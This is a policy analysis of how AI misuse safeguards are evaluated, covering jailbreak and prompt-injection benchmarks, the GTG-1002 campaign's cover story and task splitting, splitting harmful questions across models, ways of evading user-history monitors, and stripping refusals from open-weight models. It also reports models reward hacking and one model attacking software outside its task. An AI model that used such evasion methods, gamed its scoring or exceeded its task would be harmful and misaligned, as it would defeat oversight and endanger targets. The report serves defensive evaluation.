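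Eight of the comparisons come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads text that an attacker has tampered with. The table shows the share of cases in which each attack succeeded, first AgentDojo's own fixed attack and then the revising program, which could make up to 800 attempts. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

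| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, then adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, then adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15%, 90% | 0%, 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% | 59% |
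| PIGuard (filter) | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new filter on that model with the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score whether or not the filter was switched on. The defences did differ under the adaptive attack. Three of them cut the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 per cent to between 47 and 56 per cent, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have raised it again. The strongest filter, PIGuard, also stopped Gemini from finishing nearly half of the ordinary work it could otherwise do.

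With the Llama 3.3 model, the fixed attack got past MELON in 23 per cent of cases. The revising program succeeded in 76 per cent without being told anything about the defence, and in 95 per cent when the researchers gave it full details. On this one defence, the ability to adapt helped the attacker much more than inside knowledge did. This counts against relying on secrecy, as Kerckhoffs's principle would predict.

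These results are limited evidence about misuse because Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, a closely related problem in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or message that the AI system reads on the user's behalf. Both of the jailbreak defences failed.

Nasr and colleagues also left out a group of defences because their attacks would almost certainly have failed against them. With these defences, the AI agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in the text can change the plan. Attackers can't get round this by rewording an attack, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising one. But it suits only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and it is hard to see how it would help when the person giving the instructions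 is the attacker.

### The human competition

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to break defended models. Together they beat all 40 challenges without knowing which defences might be running. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the revising program succeeded in 69 per cent and the humans together succeeded in all of them.

The comparison favours the humans because the researchers counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. Hundreds of people may have tried each one, whereas the program had one run at each. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program.

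A developer who looks only at the average attempt can still miss what many attackers achieve together. On one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. For a nuisance such as spam, that would reduce the risk by more than 95 per cent. But an attacker who needs only one success would need about 250 attempts on average, and a competition with hundreds of entrants easily supplies that many.

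Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence robust. Testers can only try to break it, and the harder they try, the stronger the evidence if they fail. A developer's claim about a safeguard therefore means little without a description of the test.

### Five steps for evaluating a safeguard

The requirements that Britain's AI Security Institute wants developers to write for their safeguards are the first step in a procedure that makes room for both kinds of test:

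1. State the requirements, with the threat actors and assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards in the plan, from filters to account checks to the arrangements for keeping them up to date.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient. This may include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, static tests on existing collections of prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or at least assess it.
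4. Plan regular reassessment, since people will discover new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. The institute would like developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and publish a version without the sensitive parts.

How much a safeguard test shows depends on the attacker assumed in the threat model. A static test of last year's jailbreaks may be adequate evidence that safeguards will stop a bored teenager, but it shows almost nothing about whether they will stop a chemist willing to spend a few months on the attack. Static tests are also easy to repeat, so a developer can use them to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability.

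The fifth step is the hardest because the developer has to say how much resistance is enough. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses that problem with an example safety case, discussed in a later section.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tested deployed models in June and July 2026 with a method that anyone could apply equally to all of them. The testers collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities where people trade jailbreaks. A computer then drew 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

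*AI Security Leaderboard* reports how each combination performed on 360 harmful goals, spread evenly over five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests written so that they could hardly have an innocent purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half had obvious harmful intent. Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the testers began with eight goals per kind of threat and dropped any combination that succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new goals, and those that passed again on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 goals for at least one kind of threat.

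The four flagship models fell into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 for each kind of threat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 for each kind of threat |

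Expertise helped greatly against the weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. Expertise made no difference against the stronger two, at least when the expert had to choose all the attacks beforehand. The tests also found no universal jailbreak for the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

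The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, checks each cheaply and tests only the promising ones thoroughly:

cost ≈ price of one attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts needed to check each combination

For the two stronger models, the second of these numbers is unknown because no attack worked, so FAR.AI used a standard statistical rule instead. If 1,000 random draws all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker drawing at random should therefore expect to need at least 330 or so tries, which gives the $14,200. The gap between the models is more than a hundredfold, but $14,200 is a minimum only for random search, and an attacker with a better method might pay much less. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so $58 is too low for a beginner.

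FAR.AI treats passing the test as a minimum. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a model to resist these known techniques and easily found combinations of them, and developers can meet it with defences that their competitors already use and have described publicly. Failing the test shows that a model lacks protection its developer could have added, but passing shows much less because FAR.AI left out every method that revises an attack in response to the model's answers. Such methods cost too much to run across so many goals, and *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

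Grading errors are another reason to read the zeros cautiously. An automated grader decided which answers counted as harmful help, and when people checked a sample, they found it had missed 24 per cent of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biological goals would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed. The misses are probably spread less evenly than that, because the expert's combinations did produce ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Still, random search's failure to find one for biology on any of the four flagship models is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

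The leaderboard does count against the most pessimistic reading of Nasr and colleagues, that defences are hopeless. FAR.AI's testers attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. In their experience of red-teaming these companies' models, the current safeguards are imperfect but much more robust than earlier ones.

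### Why two teams disagreed about GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, records that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing up to then, often within hours. Some of them worked through long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, without appearing to make the model less capable. Similarly, the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, while FAR.AI found none.

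Both results can be correct, because the two teams tested the model in different ways.

| | FAR.AI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 combinations chosen beforehand | Attacks developed with live feedback over several rounds |
| What the testers could see | The model's answers | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts in real time |
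| Tasks | One request, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Included long tasks carried out by an agent |
| Timing | After release | Before release, with fixes between rounds |
| Universal jailbreaks | None for any kind of threat | Some for cyber in every round |

Access is the explanation most favourable to OpenAI. The company points out that real attackers can't see the classifiers' verdicts. An attacker with an ordinary account learns only that the system has blocked a request. Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, which may have helped. But the institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, so those fixes probably didn't remove the underlying weakness.

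Nobody has varied access, skill and time separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The MELON figures suggest that an attacker who can adapt but knows nothing about the defence keeps most of the advantage. If that holds for OpenAI's safeguards, a skilled attacker without special access would probably still succeed, but would need longer than the institute's few hours, perhaps days or weeks. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

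OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time in an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it solved without a jailbreak. With the blocking on, it solved 10 per cent at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The final zero is a static result, because OpenAI had already studied the attack. It is good evidence that the repair worked but very little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a new jailbreak.

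Four private red teams with access similar to the institute's also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. The institute's results suggest that finding and fixing jailbreaks one at a time had not yet eliminated them all, which a reader could have missed if the system card had included only the private teams' testing.

### What counts as universal

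Organisations also define a "universal" jailbreak differently. FAR.AI requires success on three quarters of a fixed set of goals. OpenAI means a jailbreak that works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. As a first check, it asked its private red teams only for forbidden answers on several examples. A jailbreak that works on 60 per cent of requests would pass OpenAI's first check and fail FAR.AI's. This difference alone could produce a count of zero universal jailbreaks in one report and several in another.

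The threshold that matters depends on the attacker's goal. The dismissed waterworks technician may need answers to a dozen questions about one control system, and a jailbreak that works on half of all cyber requests could be enough if he can rephrase the rest. Someone who wants an agent to carry out a long intrusion may need it to keep working for hundreds of steps. Neither definition measures how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum has released a first framework for rating severity, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A later section discusses such scales.

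### Switching between providers

FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model could try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that frontier AI "is only as safe as its weakest model".

In an attack tree, the four models form an OR node because an attacker needs only one of them. The cost of getting help is therefore the lowest cost of breaking any model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose. For chemical threats, FAR.AI estimated that breaking Grok 4.5 would cost $102 and breaking Claude Fable 5 more than $14,200. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking its model, an attacker who could manage with Grok would still pay $102. If SpaceXAI matched Anthropic's safeguards, he could switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $307, three times as much. Among the four models, his cost would rise more than a hundredfold only if Google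 DeepMind strengthened its safeguards too.

However, the claim is too strong, because a model that breaks easily is no use to an attacker if it can't answer his question. FAR.AI measured whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was accurate or how much it would help. If only the best-defended models can supply a missing step, their safeguards still determine how hard the attack is. This may apply to the most capable models for a few months after release, until others catch up. Switching models also takes some effort and means opening new accounts, which gives other companies a chance to notice.

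A company assessing its own safeguards therefore has to look at its competitors' models, both to decide whether it can relax its safeguards and to see how much stronger ones would prevent. If a rival model with easily broken safeguards can already do the same dangerous task, strengthening its own will prevent little until the rival's safeguards improve. This gives companies a reason to agree on minimum safeguards, and FAR.AI's standard is an attempt to set them. The standard can't help with models that people run on their own computers, which FAR.AI did not test.

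### Whether real attackers are as good as researchers

Much of this evidence comes from people who break safeguards professionally. Nasr and colleagues had experts, large computing budgets and competitors trying to win a prize, and the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning. Most people who want to misuse a chatbot have none of these. They paste in a prompt they found online, and may well stop when it fails. A company that judged every safeguard by how it held up against the best attackers might discard one that worked well against everybody else.

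Nasr and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that filters are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, which makes them useful as one component of a defence. OpenAI's threat model is similar. Its cyber safeguards aim to deny help to groups attempting three kinds of catastrophic attack, and to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. For biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the attacker considerably.

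OpenAI makes a related argument about cyber attacks, which it expects to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It says the attacker's cost would grow "exponentially" if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. But attack trees add the costs of the steps, so a hundred equally costly jailbreaks would cost a hundred times as much as one. The cost would grow faster only if a failure forced the attacker to start again, for instance because OpenAI had closed the attacker's account. In either case, a universal jailbreak removes the problem because the attacker can reuse it at every step, which is why OpenAI concentrates on universal ones.

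However, less skilled attackers can copy a jailbreak that a more skilled one has found, and the online communities from which FAR.AI took many of its techniques exist partly to share jailbreaks. In the earlier example of a thousand would-be misusers, a shared universal jailbreak would also let through the 990 whom a refusal had stopped.

Sharing a jailbreak also has a disadvantage for attackers, because the more widely it circulates, the sooner the developer sees it and blocks it. FAR.AI's testers rewrote the public techniques because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions in circulation. A jailbreak posted on a public forum may be useful to a thousand people for only a short time, while one that a small group keeps to itself could last for months. The danger depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and responds. This supports the institute's fourth step, regular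 reassessment, and OpenAI says it continues automated red-teaming after release.

Attackers can also increasingly use automation in place of their own skill. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but five years later Nasr and colleagues used programs to break most of the 12 defences they tested. Human experts still did better on the hardest cases, but the program that revised its attacks used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, to write its new attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI added a description of GPT-Red to its system card. OpenAI trains this model to find new attacks by playing against the defending model, and reserves it for testing its own systems. An attacker who could build something similar, or get a good general-purpose model to do the same work, would no longer need much skill of their own.

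A threat model can accommodate both sides of this argument if it separates the people who find jailbreaks from the people who use them. There may be few finders, and their skill determines whether a jailbreak exists. The number of users depends on how widely the finders share it and how long it keeps working. A test with fixed attacks imitates a user with an old jailbreak reasonably well, but a developer needs testers who adapt to learn about the finders.

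### Models released since September 2026

Newer models have come out since FAR.AI's tests, and two public projects to measure them launched on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests models privately for AI developers, announced a tracker with 17 benchmarks, including some for chemical and biological risks. It pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It highlighted results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its task is scored. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, did this in 0.7 to 9.5 per cent of cases. These rates describe how the models behave on ordinary work and don't measure whether a person could jailbreak them.

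Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) comes closer to the question. It introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a new one, which tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index also measures whether a model still answers harmless questions, so a developer can't score well with a model that refuses everything. Since the new evaluation uses common techniques, a good score should count as a minimum, like a good result on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

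The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the classifiers that block cyber attacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute was studying what the model does of its own accord. The result is a reason for strong safeguards around Astra, but testing those safeguards would require switching the classifiers back on and letting the attackers adapt.

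## The 2025 espionage campaign that passed itself off as security testing

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers were using Claude to break into other organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. They also split the work they gave Claude into tasks that each looked harmless.

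### How the operation worked

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

The operators built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets the model run commands as well as give advice. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided at the end what data to take. Copies of the model did most of the work in between, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen files. Anthropic estimates from the pace and number of requests that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic says that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

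The operators' software kept track of the overall plan, while each copy of the model received a single technical task without an explanation of its purpose.

The model reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The operators relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. A state group with skilled hackers might have broken into the same few organisations without AI, and Anthropic offers no comparison with the group's earlier attacks. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable attacker found the model worth using, but weaker evidence of how much uplift it gave.

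Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Anthropic has not published the date on which the operation began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran unnoticed.

### Why the cover story worked

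Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers ask AI models for much the same help as malicious hackers do, and a model that refused all such requests would leave defenders worse off. The cover story was therefore plausible, and it was easy for the operators to tell.

The model's refusals worked only if attackers chose to be honest about who they were. The MIT researchers' DNA buyer exploited the same weakness when he gave suppliers a false employer. A developer could ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as written permission from the organisation being tested. Trusted access, which a later section covers, relies on this kind of vetting.

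Checking identities would not have been enough, because the safeguards also assumed that a single request would reveal a harmful purpose. Security teams routinely test whether passwords work, so even a careful reviewer who saw only that request would have had little reason to object. The evidence was in the sequence of requests, in which the same customer looked for a way into a network, collected its passwords and copied its files.

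### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other security teams look for the same intruder). Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution to China or the number of break-ins. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that some unnamed researchers urge caution because independent validation is limited. When Anthropic published further cases in September 2026, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

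Anthropic's accounts also contain small inconsistencies. Anthropic first announced that the attack made "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. According to the full report, the operators claimed to be employees of security firms, but according to the announcement, they told Claude that it was the employee. Neither point affects the main finding.

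Anthropic has an interest in how people read the story, because it sells the model and argues in the same report that defenders need it. But the report also shows that Anthropic's safeguards failed, which a company is unlikely to invent for publicity. Its basic account of what happened on its own service is therefore fairly credible. The attribution needs more support, since it rests on evidence that only Anthropic and perhaps the authorities have seen.

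The later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is easier to check because it gives indicators of compromise for several operations and notes that Microsoft had separately described one Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through the wireless network.

### Experiments with harmless-looking parts

Before the campaign, researchers had shown that an attacker could get dangerous help from a model that never answered a dangerous question. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, considered an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that complies with almost any request. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part of a job to the capable model and the easy but harmful part to the weaker one.

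One experiment tested whether AI models could produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. It covered 300 cases, made up of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, the more capable model, never produced a flawed program by itself, and the open-weight Llama 2 70B did so in 2 or 3 per cent of cases. When Claude wrote sound code and Llama then added the flaw, they succeeded in 43 per cent of cases.

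The gain depended on the weak model. Another open-weight model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help. In a second experiment, on 130 hacking tasks, the best combination reached 22 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for its weaker model alone. Jones and colleagues used one AI model to write the tasks and another to judge the answers, because experts would have cost too much, so the exact percentages may not hold for real attacks. They also did not try hard to jailbreak the capable model, though jailbreaking might have worked better for some tasks.

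Better refusals would not have prevented these results, because the capable model did nothing that a refusal is meant to stop. A company that tests its model in isolation will therefore miss some of the uplift. Its testers need the weaker models an attacker would have, and they need to repeat the test when someone releases a better one.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, because well-guarded models answered nearly all existing questions about dangerous biology without objection. The team had a model rewrite such questions to be more harmful and kept only those that met three conditions: strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused to give it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates.

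The attacker in this test used a small open-weight model to break each question into innocent-looking ones, put them to a stronger model and assemble the answers. It could call the stronger model up to 12 times per question. The table compares the share of correct answers when the attacker asked directly, used the most successful of four ordinary jailbreaks, or split the question with the best method the team found.

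| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts made the most difference with GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question but answered 48 per cent of the partial ones. An ordinary jailbreak worked better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often answered direct questions. As companies make their models harder to jailbreak, attackers will have more reason to split their questions.

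The jump from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent exaggerates the uplift, however. The questions were multiple choice, and the weak model alone scored about as well as someone guessing, well above zero. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attacker's score minus the weak model's, which gives a smaller figure. Answering fifty multiple-choice questions is also very different from laboratory work, where an attacker has to notice and correct mistakes.

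### Monitoring a user's whole history

A monitor that reads one request at a time has little evidence of harm when someone splits a harmful question across several requests. Brown and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split questions. After the team trained it on examples of both attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

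The team then had the monitor judge users instead of individual requests. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, however old, and a model read them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one, probably because seeing a pattern in scattered requests takes more reasoning than spotting a single bad one.

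An attacker who expects such monitoring can bury harmful requests among ordinary ones. This defeats a monitor that looks only at recent requests, because the ordinary ones push the harmful ones out of view. It works less well against a monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests, but adding enough ordinary requests still caused many false alarms.

Because attackers are rare, even a good monitor can flag far more honest users than attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a million users, ten of them attackers, and that its monitor catches nine in ten attackers but wrongly flags one in a hundred honest users. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 honest users. The company could not reasonably ban them all, so it would need people to look into the cases, as Anthropic's investigators did. A good monitor is therefore more useful for choosing whom to investigate than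 for issuing automatic bans.

The company also has to keep the records. Some customers have agreements that a developer will not retain their conversations, and hospitals or law firms may have good reasons to want this. One platform that Anthropic investigated in 2026 used a service with no retention to hide its users' requests.

Brown and colleagues assume that the company can trace every request to one user. The waterworks technician could escape a monitor that relies on this, because he uses four accounts and a second company's assistant.

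### False accounts, bans and regional blocks

The best evidence about false accounts comes from a commercial dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another, usually a larger one. A February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum calls distillation adversarial when someone does it covertly or without permission, often in breach of the terms of use. The Forum warns that the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. It considers detection a significant technical challenge because each method it describes also has innocent uses. For example, someone who asks a model to explain its reasoning might be a student or might be collecting training data.

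Bans do little to stop an organisation with enough accounts, as Anthropic's September 2026 report shows. In it, Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly three million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published only part of its evidence, so these totals are one side's figures.

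Anthropic does not offer its service in China, Russia or Iran, but a regional block relies on where a connection appears to come from. According to the report, intermediaries get round this by sending requests through other countries, and they open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When Anthropic sees signs of this, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. That makes evasion harder, but other companies' experience suggests it won't stop everyone. One Russian-speaking criminal in the report got through the identity checks of exchanges and online marketplaces, partly by tricking real people into completing them.

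Stolen access keys create a harder problem, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. In spring 2026 one French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using stolen keys to target European political parties, media and related organisations. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners, and this mixing hides misuse from a monitor that relies on a user's history. Banning such an account stops the attacker only temporarily and also cuts off the victim.

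Safeguards that respond to what someone asks, whoever they claim to be, can still work when bans fail. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Claude Fable's computer security skills. Anthropic says that Fable's stronger safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. FAR.AI's testers had warned that attackers might switch providers in this way. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information through the Frontier Model Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The same channel could help them recognise someone who splits dangerous questions between companies if it covered misuse as well as theft.

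### Misuse cases disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators conclude that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker they studied, from state services to individuals. Free software now provides much of the coordination that GTG-1002 had to build.

Several operators also used false identities or harmless-looking requests. One person, whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer, posed as an American defence supplier while drafting documents for an anti-torpedo system. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to look for ways to buy European equipment despite trade controls. Anthropic found his case hard to detect because his requests for prices, tender documents and supplier lists were "individually mundane".

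The biological cases are closer to the catastrophic harm that AI companies fear, although Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved intended any. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developers then arranged to send biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

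In another case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The whole exchange took place on Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the riskiest subjects. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited. The safeguard didn't depend on the researcher's honesty about identity or location, but it covered only the subjects Anthropic had chosen to block. In two further cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design. It is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were looking for new compounds that might be medicines or poisons.

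Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical subjects, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to vetted users. That would exclude the operators of covert platforms unless they passed the vetting. Since some of these researchers work at genuine institutions, the vetting would have to consider what an institution does with its research as well as whether it exists.

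### Who is missing from company reports

A company's threat-intelligence reports describe only the misuse it has found, and the people it catches may differ from those it misses. Anthropic writes that obvious malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since more sophisticated ones hide their purpose. It also chose the September cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

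A larger sample has the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators had identified them. It found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised the model's work than for their technical skill. That may be true of attackers in general, but these users are probably also easier to detect, because running many copies of a model for days produces a great deal of suspicious traffic. A person who needs answers to a dozen careful questions about a pathogen leaves much less to find, and would be missing from the sample even if such people were common.

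The absence of cases can also mislead. Apart from one distillation campaign, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the September cases. Their stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, as Zhipu's experience suggests, or the attackers who got through may have been good enough to escape notice. FAA officials faced a similar choice of explanations before 2001, and they took ten years without a domestic hijacking as proof that their checkpoints worked.

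Outsiders sometimes find misuse that a company has missed. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. The operator had been using Claude to write material for a local radio station. If AI companies published how many of their cases began with outside tips, readers could roughly judge how much the companies' own monitoring misses.

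## Licences and built-in refusals on models that anyone can download

Anthropic could study its attackers, close their accounts and warn their targets because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer seeing how they use it. Microsoft and NVIDIA concede in joint guidance that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" on such models, as Help Net Security reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise companies that run the models to add their own controls. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but attackers won't add controls that prevent their own misuse.

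A downloaded model still has two safeguards, a licence that lists forbidden uses and training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Once an attacker has the weights on his own computer, both work only if he chooses to respect them. The licence deters people who care what it forbids or fear a lawsuit. The refusals come from the weights, which he can change by training the model further (fine-tuning).

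An attacker can sometimes get past a model's refusal just by asking again. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused testers' hacking tasks, but that a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. On a company's server, repeated attempts might at least have triggered a monitor.

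### The military chatbot built on Llama

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, published a paper about a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it by further training an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on military data. According to Mobile World Live, they wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) brought the work to public attention that November.

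Llama's licence explicitly forbade military use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Mobile World Live reports that Meta rejected the allegation that chatbots built on its model had military applications. The licence gave Meta grounds to object to military use but no way to take the model back. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the terms for the later Llama 3 also prohibit military applications and remain difficult to enforce.

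ChatBIT is much better evidence about licences than about harm. Reuters described potential applications, not use in the field, and a small, early model was probably of very little help to an army with its own AI programme. The case also came to light only because the researchers published a paper. A group that wanted to hide its work would not have published one, so nobody can tell from known breaches how often people ignore such licences.

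### Removing the refusals

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, from October 2026, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones as released, but models altered to remove their refusals failed every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after the alteration.

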